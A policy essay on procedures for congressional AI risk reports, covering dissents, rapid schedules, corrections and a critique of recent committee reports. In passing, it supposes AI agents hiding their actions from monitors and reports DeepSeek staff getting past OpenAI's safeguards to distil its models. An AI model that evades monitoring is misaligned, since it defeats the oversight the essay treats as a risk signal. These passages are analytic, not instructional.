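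An AI committee could easily make the same mistake. If its members' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from 0.1 to 30 percent, they may decide to give no number, and readers may take the omission to mean that the chance is negligible.

Dang gives several other reasons for minority reports. A minority report lets readers compare two interpretations of the same facts and see which evidence and value judgments the majority relied on. The majority is also more careful when it expects one. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Supreme Court justice, wrote that a good dissent led the justice writing the main opinion to clarify it. Minority reports also let dissenters stay in the group and get credit for the work instead of resigning.

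The evidence for these benefits is thin. From 1977 to 2013, the National Institutes of Health convened panels on disputed medical questions and allowed minority reports. The panels produced more than 160 reports but only three minority reports. This suggests that most experts won't abuse the option, but it may also mean that dissenters felt pressure to keep quiet. In a psychology project with 21 laboratories, the option to record dissent reassured participants who held opposing theories, though none of them used it. Neither example shows that dissents made the conclusions more accurate.

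### Three objections

A dissent can create false balance, because readers may give two people the same weight as eleven. The fuel economy committee dealt with this by writing "all but two members" in the finding itself. Some views may also be too weak to deserve space. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* suggests three signs of improper dissent: it comes from a politically illegitimate process, it unfairly makes others bear the consequences of a mistake, or it demands a standard of evidence outside the accepted range. The last sign is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because experts disagree about what evidence should count. A committee would do better to print a weak dissent with a good answer than to decide in advance which experts are fringe.

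The right to dissent may also give holdouts leverage, because an author could threaten to dissent unless the others soften a finding. The threat is strongest just before a deadline. But a holdout has more power in a group that requires everyone to sign, because one refusal can block the whole report. In 2001 the majority kept its estimate and the dissenters published their objection. A committee can reduce holdouts' leverage by setting an early deadline for dissents and requiring evidence for them, so that the others can more easily ignore an empty threat.

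The third objection is that opponents will quote the dissent to discredit the report. Dang cites evidence that even modest disagreement among scientists reduces public support for environmental policies, and warns that powerful interests could use minority reports to delay action. In response, she proposes that dissenters sign their names, and says minority reports may not suit a group that special interests have already captured. In the fuel economy case, opponents of stricter standards quoted the majority's finding and attacked the dissent. They would have done much the same if Greene and Keller had stayed silent. Politicians can misuse any sentence, and if a committee hides a real disagreement that later leaks, its critics will have a stronger case against it.

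If experts disagree, some loss of public confidence in the finding may be appropriate. The committee's task is to tell Congress how strong the evidence is, and reporting dissent is part of that task.

### Rules for an AI risk report

Most disagreements between authors can be recorded in the summary, without a separate statement. Before the group discusses a main claim, every author should write down how likely they think it is, so that the most senior person's number doesn't influence the rest. The summary can then give the spread in one line, such as "Seven authors estimated 5 to 20 percent, and two estimated below 1 percent." A member of Congress would learn more from that than from "experts disagree."

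An author should be able to write a dissent when the disagreement would change a claim's likelihood term, its confidence level or a recommendation. The dissent should be no longer than two pages, with any calculations in an annex, and should cover the points in the table. The second column applies these points to the 2001 dissent, and the third gives an invented example.

| What to state | Greene and Keller | An AI dissent |
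|---|---|---|
| Claim disputed | Smaller, lighter cars probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993 | People are very unlikely (5–20 percent) to lose control of an AI system by 2035 in a way that kills over a million people |
| Who disagrees | Two of 13 members | Two of nine authors |
| Their own view | Nobody can measure the effect, and it may have been zero | About 0.5 percent, with low confidence |
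| Evidence | Crash tests, stability measurements, and poor data on drivers | The committee's estimate relies on a survey that one expert in six answered |
| What would settle it | Better records of who drives which cars, and where | Nothing before 2035, but the dissenters would go above 5 percent if AI agents in ordinary use often hid their actions from monitors by 2028 |
| Effect on recommendations | None, since they disputed only the safety finding | Drop the licensing proposal but keep the reporting of incidents |
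| Authors' answer | Lund, at the hearing: Kahane had dealt with the earlier criticism | The survey is weak, but the dissenters' figure has no better source |

The entry on what would settle the question is the hardest to fill in for AI. Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right, so the majority and the dissenters should look for an earlier result that their views predict differently. Sometimes they will not find one. Two authors may expect the same test results next year and still disagree about 2035, because one thinks that much more capable systems will behave differently. In that case the dissenters should write that no available test can decide between the two views.

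The entry on recommendations may save Congress from arguing over risk estimates that don't affect its decision. Requiring companies to report serious incidents could make sense whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent or 15 percent, but a ban on training larger models may be much harder to justify at the lower figure.

Dissenters should finish their draft in time for the outside reviewers to read it with the full report. If the reviewers agree with the dissenters, the authors can change the finding. Otherwise, the authors should answer in print, directly after the dissent and at no greater length. The dissenters should see the answer before publication so they can correct any misstatement of their view. The summary should give the number of dissenters next to the disputed claim, with a page reference.

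The monitor who checks the answers to reviewers could also decide whether a dissent meets these requirements. The chair should not be able to reject a dissent, because the chair is the person most likely to find it inconvenient.

Staff who work for the chair may be afraid to sign a dissent. Reporting the spread of likelihood estimates without naming who gave them partly solves this problem. Outside authors can sign more freely, which is a reason to include a few.

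### Keeping party dissent separate

A technical dissent disputes whether a claim is true or how likely it is. A party dissent usually disputes what the government should do about it, or how the chair ran the inquiry. Members are entitled to raise both objections, but readers should be able to tell them apart from an expert's doubts about the evidence. The committee should therefore print the report authors' technical dissents beside the findings they dispute, and members' views in a separate section at the end.

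A dissent should be labeled technical or partisan according to its content. Otherwise, a majority could dismiss a sound factual objection as partisan because the ranking member wrote it. If a member's statement identifies a claim and gives evidence against it, the drafters should answer it like any other technical dissent. They can leave other members to answer a statement that new AI rules would help China or that the committee is too close to technology companies.

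A committee cannot make members' views meet the evidence requirements, because the chamber's rules let members file views without conditions, but it can make useful views easier to write. Staff for both parties should get the full draft on the day it goes to the reviewers, so that they have weeks to read it before the two or three days allowed for filing. The committee could also offer each side's staff a session with the authors and let members endorse a technical dissent by adding their names to it.

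Task forces have no such filing rules, so their leaders should agree on some before the work starts, while nobody knows who will be in the minority. Ten working days for filing would be reasonable. When one party's staff writes a report alone, it could send the other side a copy ten days before release and offer to print its reply. The other side may leak the copy or refuse the offer, and the staff should record any refusal in the report.

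## Meeting the legislative timetable and correcting the report later

Outside review, dissents and disclosure take time, and Congress often can't wait. A full report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took 24 months on average, as long as a Congress lasts. Congressional staff complained to OTA's 1993 review team that reports often missed the markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill.

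AI also changes while a report is being written. The coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish at least tripled in length in a year, according to Bengio and colleagues' figures. At that rate, the models available at the end of a two-year study would handle tasks nine times as long as the models at the start could. A United Nations panel on AI warned in July 2026 that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

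Speed can make a report less reliable. The 2001 fuel economy committee, which had about five months, had to correct calculation errors afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists cites research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice must be relevant, credible and legitimate to affect decisions. They also found that most efforts to improve one of these qualities weaken the others.

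### Studies that were both quick and useful

Two of the 18 OTA reports in the 1993 sample took much less time than the rest. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took about six months of one person's work and mainly set out the policy questions. *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* examined one controversial option in detail. One person wrote it in 15 months and thought a second person could have cut that to under a year. Both project directors had run several assessments and already knew something about the subject.

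OTA staff and congressional staff considered both reports good and useful. This is encouraging, but the team had no time to evaluate OTA's other experiments with short studies, some of which may have gone badly.

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), a research office in the British Parliament, produces about 30 major briefings a year with 13 permanent staff. Its head, Bennett (2026), describes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* how it writes its main type of briefing, the POSTnote, in 13 weeks. A doctoral student on a fellowship does most of the research and drafting under a supervisor, conducting at most 15 interviews and finishing a draft by week eight. Two parliamentary colleagues read the draft, and then outside reviewers have ten working days to comment on its accuracy, impartiality and focus. The text can't exceed 3,600 words, excluding a standalone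 summary, headings and charts, and it contains no conclusions or recommendations from POST.

The 13 weeks don't cover all of the work. POST also invites experts to submit information online, usually for six to eight weeks, and the student relies on their submissions from the start. Bennett says a briefing usually takes three to six months.

GAO can respond to Congress at several speeds. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), its experts can answer a technical question in as little as 24 hours, and its two-page Science & Tech Spotlights typically take three months. It also reported on a proposed academy for digital services in three months by convening experts and summarizing their discussion. In less than nine months, it bought 12 prenatal supplements, had a laboratory test them, and found that 11 did not fully match their labels. GAO could make a strong claim about the supplements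 quickly because the question was narrow and a test could answer it, while the academy report could only present what a group of experts thought.

### What to shorten

Narrowing the scope is the safest way to save time. A committee could study AI attacks on hospitals in four months, but not AI and national security. CAPE's *Rapid Evidence Assessments* (2023), a British guide for people who commission quick reviews, lists ill-defined questions and unrealistic expectations among the pitfalls of such reviews. A committee can also limit the number of interviews and the length of the report.

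Panel review can also cut waiting time. Researchers described a pilot at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, in which a panel completed three rounds of review in a week. After discussion, the reviewers had slightly less confidence in the manuscript and agreed with one another slightly more. But the week did not include the time spent choosing the panel, and a single manuscript is much easier to review than a long report. A committee should therefore recruit reviewers early and pay them, as OTA's team also suggested for short studies.

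A committee should not skip judging how reliable each source is. *Rapid reviews*, from the UK Health Security Agency, makes this step optional only in reviews that map or scope the research on a subject, and an AI report that gives likelihoods goes beyond that. The committee should also keep outside review, however short the document. The National Academies' *Acknowledgment of Reviewers* shows that even one of their short letter reports went through it.

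Publishing interim results often takes more time than it saves. OTA's team warned that interim products did not fit well with its panels and reviews and inevitably delayed the final report. Staff on one project spent as much time analysing bills as writing the assessment. An outside expert also urged OTA to resist short-term requests, arguing that it was the only place in the federal government where people could think about long-term issues. The office proposed in H.R. 10946 would have the same problem if its two-week answers took up most of its staff's time.

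The table suggests limits for four kinds of product. The figures are rough, but the OTA, GAO and POST examples mostly fit them.

| Product | Time | Staff time | Outside reviewers | What it may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full study | 18–24 months | 50–100 staff-months | Eight or more, plus an advisory panel | Findings on a whole subject, with likelihoods, and a comparison of policy options |
| Rapid study | 4–9 months | 6–20 staff-months | Eight | Findings on one question, with likelihoods, from evidence gathered by a stated date |
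| Short briefing | 1–3 months | 1–4 staff-months | Two or three | What published research has found and where experts disagree, with no new likelihoods or recommendations |
| Private answer | 1 day to 2 weeks | A few days | None | The view of the staff who wrote it |

### Labels that readers will notice

Few people noticed the disclaimer in the preface to Carter's 1984 missile defence paper. Readers are more likely to notice a label in the title. The United Nations panel called its July document a "Preliminary Report", and Xinhua kept "preliminary" in its headline. One headline is weak evidence, but journalists and staff tend to copy titles. "Preliminary" also implies that a final version will follow, so a committee that doesn't plan one should choose another word.

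The label should also state the document's limits. POST's *Rapid Evidence Assessments* warns that these research reviews are less exhaustive than systematic reviews and that nobody should rely on them as advice.

A committee could label its quick papers "Staff briefing" in the title, page headers and suggested citation. For example, a cover might read: "Staff briefing: AI and hospital cyberattacks. This is not a finding of the committee. Two outside experts reviewed it. It covers evidence up to March 1, 2027, and its test results expire on September 1, 2027."

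### A 120-day schedule

This schedule is for a rapid study with four full-time authors, or about 16 staff-months. It assumes that before day 1 the chair and the ranking member have agreed on the question, the authors and the charge to reviewers. Settling these could easily take another month.

| Days | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 20 | Publish the request page and the authors' disclosure forms, and take comments on them. Search the literature and ask companies for data. GAO starts choosing reviewers and finishes by day 40. |
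| 21–40 | 20 | Hold the first drafting meeting and up to 15 interviews. Write an evidence entry for each main claim. |
| 41–45 | 5 | Two reviewers read the outline and the main evidence. Authors separately write down their likelihood estimates. |
| 46–65 | 20 | Write the draft, starting with the summary. Dissenters write their statements. |
| 66–70 | 5 | Check every claim in the summary against the chapters. |
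| 71–84 | 14 | Eight reviewers and both parties' staff read the draft. Companies and agencies comment on the passages about them. |
| 85–99 | 15 | Answer the comments, revise the text, answer dissents and look for newer test results. |
| 100–104 | 5 | The monitor checks the answers and writes a statement. |
| 105–118 | 14 | Members decide on release and write their views. |
| 119–120 | 2 | Prepare the files and release them. |

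Writing takes 20 days, and checking and review take more than twice as long. If the authors fall behind, they should drop a claim or a chapter and record this in the introduction rather than cut the review, as a chair will be tempted to do.

OTA's project directors reported that they had to rush in the last few weeks when they left the policy options until late. The authors should therefore list the options by day 40, so that the two early reviewers can see them.

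A report that relies on classified evidence probably can't be finished in 120 days, because officials would have to clear the text again after the revisions. Congress can help by requesting reports earlier. OTA's team noted that some reports were late because the committee had requested them too late.

### Releasing the report

The summary should follow the order of the chapters. In four of the 18 OTA reports in the 1993 sample, the structure of the summary did not match the chapters. The team that reviewed the reports also wanted every long report to have an index, but its own document says in some places that eight reports lacked one and in another that ten did. Somebody probably confused the reports that had an index with those that didn't. Tracing each figure in the summary back to its source would have revealed the discrepancy.

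An AI risk report should number its main claims and use the same numbers in the summary, chapters and evidence entries. An index helps even in a searchable file, because a reader who searches for "hacking" will miss a passage that uses only "intrusion". OTA's team suggested asking somebody who doesn't know the subject to read the draft and seeing how long they take to find its main conclusions. The committee could also give that person three claims from the summary and ask them to find the evidence for each.

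Everyone should get the report at the same time, which did not happen with Carter's paper in 1984 or the fuel economy summary in 2001. If staff need a briefing before release, the authors should brief staff from both parties together. Journalists who receive advance copies should all get the same complete text. A report on AI companies could affect share prices, so the committee should publish it when the markets are closed.

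### Corrections, updates and expiry dates

The National Academies do not revise or remove reports that have passed their review, even if the science has changed. This rule protects findings from sponsors or politicians who want them removed. The Academies do, rarely, correct minor factual errors soon after publication, marking and explaining each correction. They may also begin a new study of the subject. In August 2026 the Academies still took down the climate chapter of the judges' manual, but the manual was a joint publication and the rule may not have covered it.

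A drawback of the rule is that someone who finds an old report may not know it is out of date. POST has a similar *Editorial policy*, under which it corrects factual errors but does not normally update its publications for new information.

The International AI Safety Report covers new evidence in shorter updates between full editions. A full edition came out in January 2025, followed by "Key Updates" on October 15 and November 25 and the next full edition in February 2026. The report team's article in Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explains that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were a recent development in January but ordinary tools by October. The *Second Key Update* (2025) covers only technical safeguards and risk management, so it did not require redoing the whole assessment.

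These practices are compatible, because a Key Update is a separate document and leaves the original as it was. A congressional committee should use both:

- If the report was wrong when it came out, correct the text, mark the change with a date and a reason, and keep the old version online.
- If the facts have changed since, leave the text alone and publish a dated update, with a link to it at the top of the original.

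The committee should also name someone to update the report, because its chair may change after an election and a task force may no longer exist. GAO would be a natural choice. Updates matter for years. OTA's team found several cases in which Congress passed laws that drew on a report about five years old.

An expiry date warns readers even if nobody writes an update. Suppose a report finds in March 2027 that AI cannot carry out a certain cyberattack, which would take a skilled person eight hours, because the best models can finish only tasks that take that person two. A rough estimate of how long the finding will last is:

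months until expiry = doubling time × log₂(task length needed ÷ task length shown)

The attack is four times as long, so the length of task the models can complete must double twice. The tripling that Bengio and colleagues reported means a doubling about every 7.6 months, so two doublings would take 15 months. But leading models went from half an hour to about eight hours of work in roughly the year to December 2026, a doubling every three months, and at that rate two would take only six months. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, and a model may fail at an attack for reasons other than its length. The committee should print the earlier date, September 2027. Under the 120-day schedule, a test from day 40 would be 80 days old at release, so the authors need to look for newer results during the revision.

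### Checking which forecasts came true

One year after release, and again after three years, the committee should publish a list of the report's forecasts and what happened. For this to work, the report must give each forecast a date and name who will judge the result, because an undated forecast such as "AI will increasingly threaten hospitals" can never be shown to be wrong.

If a report calls ten events "likely", or 55 to 80 percent, then between 5.5 and 8 of them should happen on average. Even if the events were independent and each had only a 55 percent chance, three or fewer would happen about one time in ten, so a result that low is a warning but doesn't prove that the authors were overconfident. AI forecasts are also rarely independent, since many of them will fail together if progress slows.

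The list should include forecasts that proved accurate and those that nobody can judge yet. It should also include the dissenters' forecasts and any early signs that they and the majority named in advance.

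## How recent congressional AI reports measure up

Congress does not require its committees to name their drafters, send drafts to outside reviewers or state how likely their claims are. Five documents published since May 2024 show how often committees do so voluntarily. In 2024 a group of senators wrote a policy roadmap, and a bipartisan House task force wrote a report on AI policy. In 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) investigated the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and Democratic staff on the Senate health committee estimated how many jobs AI could replace. In 2026 the House Intelligence Committee warned about AI in a review of the 9/11 Commission's report.

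### Two reports from 2024

The two 2024 documents come from a Congress that ended in January 2025, when AI agents were far less capable than they are now.

Four senators signed the roadmap: Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. They wrote it after nine forums on subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and national security. Their best-known proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation.

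*The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the senators' text almost line by line. He thought they had taken their spending target from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal commission that wanted to raise spending from $8 billion to $16 billion and then $32 billion over three years. The senators listed many projects, from chip research to election security grants, but did not say how they would divide the money. A reader could not tell whether testing AI for dangers would get $5 billion a year or $50 million. A spending target is a policy preference, so no evidence could prove it wrong, but the senators could have shown how they arrived at it.

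Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, noted that the forums gave it little time. He still thought the spending plan "rather good" overall, partly because it would fund federal testing of AI systems, but he expected the help for small businesses to waste money.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House task force, which had 24 members, half from each party. In December 2024 it recommended a "flexible sectoral regulatory framework", in which existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields while Congress added laws step by step.

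Fox News collected mostly favourable reactions to the report. José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University, said it "strikes the right tone". She had advised Rounds, who co-wrote the roadmap. JD Harriman, a patent lawyer, welcomed the gradual approach, saying over-regulation had stifled many areas of technology, though he named none in the remarks Fox printed. The Center for AI Policy, a research group, praised the lawmakers' work but wanted more detail on "catastrophic risks" and on how and when the frameworks would appear. Yaron Litwin, who markets a parental-control app, found the report too friendly to business. The most useful criticism for a drafter came from Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist, who said the task force had not set clear priorities among its many recommendations.

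### One checklist for the three later reports

The table applies eight tests to the reports from 2025 and 2026. "Present" means the report provides the item for its main claims, and "partial" means the item is vague or covers only some of those claims. "None" means the item does not appear on the pages listed in the last row.

| Item | DeepSeek (April 2025) | AI and jobs (October 2025) | 9/11 review (August 2026) |
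|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Republican chair and Democratic ranking member | Democratic minority staff | Full committee, under a Republican chair |
| Question published | Partial: a purpose that assumes the answer (p. 1) | Present: the senator's instruction to his staff (p. 2) | Present: the aims of the review (p. 1) |
| Authors and staff named | Partial: the two leaders (p. 9 and press releases), no drafters | Partial: the senator (p. 1), no staff | Partial: four members (front page), no staff |
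| Interests disclosed | None | None | None |
| Claims sourced | Partial: 43 notes (pp. 11–14), but the key letter is unpublished (note 29) | Partial: links for most facts, but no data behind the job estimate (p. 12) | Partial: 213 notes, but none for the main AI recommendation (p. 40) |
| Likelihood stated | Partial: "highly likely", undefined (pp. 1, 6) | Partial: no likelihood, but a clear warning of uncertainty (pp. 2, 13) | Partial: "likely" for growth in cyberattacks (p. 29), only a "possibility" for terrorism (p. 40) |
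| Outside review published | None | None | None |
| Dissent printed | None | None | None |
| Correction route given | None | None | None |
| Pages checked | 1–14 and appendix | 1–23 | 1–6 and 20–44 |

The three reports have almost the same scores, although Democrats wrote one alone and Republicans led the committees behind the other two. All three lack the same four items. Three of those items would have involved someone with a reason to find fault, such as a reviewer, a dissenter or a reader reporting a mistake. The lack of dissent is the least serious gap, because perhaps nobody disagreed, and Republicans on the health committee had no part in the report by the minority's staff.

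A low score doesn't show that a report is wrong. A committee could be right about DeepSeek even if it relies on a letter that nobody else has seen. The jobs report describes its method more openly than most, yet its estimate is weak. The scores also give every item equal weight, and another careful reader might score some items differently. They may also miss experts whom a committee consulted privately and never mentioned. Readers have to examine a report's claims to judge whether to believe it.

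### What "highly likely" rested on

Technology stocks fell in early 2025 because DeepSeek's R1 model seemed to show that advanced AI did not need billions of dollars, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). The House Select Committee on the CCP offered another explanation in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, released on April 16. The committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

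The committee gave its evidence on page 6. It had met "a number of U.S. industry leaders", who had "high confidence" that this had happened. OpenAI also wrote to the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI thought R1's phrasing resembled that of its own models.

OpenAI could have seen much of this in its own account records, so its letter counts as evidence. But the committee did not publish the letter, and the part it quoted gives no dates and no number of accounts or queries. The committee added, without citing a source, that DeepSeek's staff bought "dozens of accounts" through international banking channels. All the named or described sources were American companies that compete with DeepSeek, and the committee printed no reply from DeepSeek.

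The committee's wording also changed from one place to another, and again when its leaders announced the report.

| Where | How certain | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|
| Section heading, p. 6 | "Potential" | "Unauthorized" distillation |
| Finding, p. 6 | "Highly likely" | Copied American models and broke the companies' terms of service |
| Next paragraph, p. 6 | Stated as fact | "Fraudulently evaded protective measures" |
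| Summary, p. 1 | "Highly likely" | "Unlawful" distillation, "stealing" |
| Democrats' press release | "Likely" | Trained on unlawfully obtained material |
| Republicans' press release | Stated as fact | Trained on unlawfully obtained material |

The last two rows come from releases published on the same day about the same text, one by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) and the other by the majority, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The change from "unauthorized" to "unlawful" also matters because breaking a company's terms of service is not automatically a crime, and the committee cited OpenAI's terms but no statute or court ruling.

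A year later, Mahmood (2026) testified to the committee in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda. He said that OpenAI had sent the committee another memo in February 2026 accusing Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations. Anthropic had counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures are much more specific than anything in the 2025 report. But the Chinese company MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic was describing recent activity, so they provide little evidence about how DeepSeek built R1.

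Mahmood's evidence on R1 itself is mixed. He told members that independent reporting had corroborated their 2025 finding, but he cited two articles from January 2025, before the committee published it. One headline is about OpenAI's own inquiry, and the other repeats an accusation by the White House's AI adviser. He also cited the committee's own phrase "highly likely" as evidence. He thought DeepSeek had probably used only a few accounts and a few thousand samples at first, but also that the copying was substantial enough to make R1's base model call itself ChatGPT. A model could also learn to do that from ChatGPT conversations posted online.

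The later evidence supports the narrow claim that DeepSeek used American models in ways their owners forbid. A rating of "very likely" (80 to 95 percent) seems fair, with moderate confidence because the accusers are competitors. Policy depends more on how much of R1's ability came from copying, which nobody has shown publicly. Blocking DeepSeek's accounts would slow it down a lot if copying explains most of its success, but Congress would need other measures if copying explains little.

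The same need for care applies to the committee's claim that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes" tens of thousands of chips that are "currently restricted" from export to China. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis had estimated 60,000 Nvidia chips, half of them H20s. The H20s were apparently not restricted when the committee wrote this, because page 9 of its report recommends extending export controls to them. Tech Policy Press reports that the administration told Nvidia about a licence requirement for the H20 only on April 15, the day before the report's release. The other 30,000 chips are enough for "tens of thousands", but the committee did not say when DeepSeek got them, and a company can lawfully buy a chip that the government restricts later.

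The report also opens with an unnamed American AI executive, who said that the U.S. lead over China was "closer to three months" than 18. Mahmood put the gap at about seven months, based on an average since 2023 by the research group Epoch AI. The two figures cover different periods, so the executive may have been right about April 2025. But because the executive is unnamed, readers cannot tell how they measured the gap or whether their company would benefit if Congress thought the lead was small.

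The committee's leaders from both parties promoted the report together and demanded answers from Nvidia. Critics focused on OpenAI's role. Gizmodo pointed out that a company known for taking other people's content without permission was now complaining about the same treatment, and wrote that there was "no violin small enough". Gizmodo's criticism of OpenAI is fair, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleged. Gizmodo would have had less to reveal if the committee had disclosed OpenAI's commercial interest beside the company's quotation.

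### How the jobs report reached 97 million

The minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* on October 6, 2025, under Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who is the committee's senior member on the Democratic side. According to the report's subtitle, AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. That is almost two-thirds of the roughly 150 million jobs that employers reported in 2023.

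A chatbot's underlying model produced the estimate. The Labor Department sponsors a database that breaks occupations down into tasks, and the staff found 15,638 tasks for 774 occupations. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to put each task in one of four groups: a machine could not do it within ten years, could do it with a person's involvement, could do part of it, or could do all of it. They counted an occupation's core tasks twice as heavily as its supplemental tasks, turned the result into a percentage of workers displaced, and added up the jobs:

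jobs lost = sum over all occupations of (employment in 2023 × percentage displaced)

For example, the model's ratings gave a displacement rate of 40 percent for the country's registered nurses, who numbered about 3.3 million, so the staff counted 1.3 million lost nursing jobs. The total for all occupations was 97 million.

The formula assumes that if machines can do 40 percent of a nurse's work, hospitals will employ 40 percent fewer nurses. They might, but they might also keep the same nurses and let them spend more time with patients, or treat more people because care costs less. For truck drivers, the staff's figure was 47 percent. If software can handle the motorway but not the loading dock, every truck still needs a driver and few jobs disappear. Once it can handle everything, nearly all of them could. A proportional rule would overestimate the losses in the first case and underestimate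 them in the second.

The ratings are also doubtful. GPT-4.1 predicted what machines would be able to do by 2035 from text written before 2025, without trying any of the tasks. The staff built on research by a team that included OpenAI employees, but that research estimated how many jobs AI would affect, and an affected task may simply get quicker. The staff instead asked which tasks AI and machines could take over.

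Nobody can redo the calculation exactly from the description on page 12. It does not include the wording of the question to GPT-4.1, the number of points for each of the four ratings, or the rule for turning points into percentages. The staff could have published these, and could have repeated the exercise with two other models and a reworded question to see how far the total moved. A range such as "40 to 110 million, depending on the model" would have been more honest than 3,310,372 lost fast-food jobs. (The range is invented.)

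The staff did warn readers. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". The warning appears on page 2, directly under the main figures and again on page 13 beside the results, where a reader would see it. Few committee reports do as well. But the staff handled some other evidence less carefully:

- On page 3 they quoted Amazon's expectation that AI would reduce its corporate workforce. On page 14 they printed the longer quotation, in which Amazon's chief executive first admits it is "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time".
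- They listed layoffs at companies such as Walmart beside the companies' remarks about AI, without evidence that AI caused the layoffs. Walmart's 70,000 job cuts took place over five years.
- They cited the World Economic Forum's finding that 40 percent of companies planned to cut staff because of AI. In the same report, the Forum projected a net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide by 2030.

Many of the report's recommendations, such as a 32-hour work week and a ban on stock buybacks, do not depend on the estimate, and Sanders had proposed several of them years earlier. A member of Congress who rejects the figure of 97 million jobs could still support them.

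*Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, opens with the 100 million figure and contrasts it with billionaires' profits. Its first paragraph does not mention ChatGPT. Sanders also wrote an article for Fox News that day, presumably to reach conservatives.

The press noticed the report's method at once. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) called the report "a ChatGPT-based analysis", and OnLabor, a labour-law blog, said the study was done by asking ChatGPT. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* also explained that staff had asked the chatbot, but its headline attributed the number to a "Senate report". Neither the Senate nor its health committee had approved the report, which is labelled "Minority Staff Report" at the top. Readers made the same mistake of attribution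 with Carter's paper in 1984.

The CHRO Association, which represents human-resources executives, opened its summary with the staff's phrase "tremendous uncertainty." In its account of the debate, Democrats stressed protecting workers and Republicans stressed innovation, so the two sides were arguing mostly about policy. The estimate can't yet be checked against events because its ten-year period runs to 2035.

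### AI and terrorism in the 9/11 review

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) is mainly about how well the intelligence agencies have worked together since 2001. For its May hearing, the committee planned to ask experts about progress on the commission's recommendations and remaining gaps (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). AI came up in the second half of the review, which dealt with new threats.

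The House Intelligence Committee says its review took a year and included classified and unclassified briefings, two public hearings and a meeting with families of the people who died on Flight 93. Members met at the Flight 93 memorial in Pennsylvania to approve it. Much of the AI material comes from the July hearing, and the endnotes often give the exact second in the video when a witness spoke, so readers can check those quotations quickly. In a footnote on page 36, the committee corrected a witness who said the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used Google glasses, when they were Meta's.

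The weakest part of the report is also the most important for AI risk. In recommendation 11, on page 40, the committee wrote that advanced language models "have the possibility of making it significantly easier" for terrorists and others to carry out more destructive attacks. It gave the example of a biological weapon and added that AI companies' safeguards are hard to make complete. It cited no source for any of this, although it could have cited the safeguards that several companies added in 2025 against this danger. The committee oversees the intelligence agencies and could have asked them for a likelihood and a level of confidence. The agencies' published threat assessment in March had also left these out for AI.

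The committee called these dangers "black swan" risks, a term for events that almost nobody expects. But security agencies have worried about terrorists with biological weapons since at least 2001, as the committee noted in the same passage. AI might change the probability of such an attack, so the lack of any estimate is a serious gap.

The committee also presented the evidence of foreign influence inconsistently. On page 30 it wrote that China and Russia "may now be conducting" campaigns to inflame American arguments over AI data centres, and cited press reports. On page 35 it quoted a witness, Seth Jones, who listed Chinese influence operations against data centres as an established example. Someone who read only page 35 would be much more certain that these operations exist than someone who read only page 30. Opponents could use the stronger claim to accuse people with ordinary objections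 to a data centre near their homes of repeating Chinese propaganda, although the committee did call such concerns "legitimate".

The committee's report introduced its main witness on AI, Benjamin Buchanan, as a professor at Johns Hopkins University, but did not mention that he had been President Biden's White House adviser on AI. Disclosing this would probably have made his testimony look like stronger evidence of agreement between the parties, since Republicans were quoting him with approval.

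The committee's leaders presented the review as bipartisan, and both parties' senior members put their names on it. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* estimated that about a tenth of the review concerned AI and criticized the committee for not proposing any specific measure to prevent a disaster. The article wrongly placed the chairman, Rick Crawford, in Arizona instead of Arkansas, but its main criticism is sound. In Recommendation 11, the committee tells the agencies and policymakers to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from terrorists, then tells the agencies to adopt AI faster. It does not specify who should act or by when.

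The committee could have written the following from evidence that was already public: "In 2025 several AI companies could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. We have asked the Director of National Intelligence to estimate by March 2027 how likely this is, and to publish as much of the answer as possible." That would commit the agencies to a date and give the next committee something to check.

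## Whether good procedure protects a report from political dismissal

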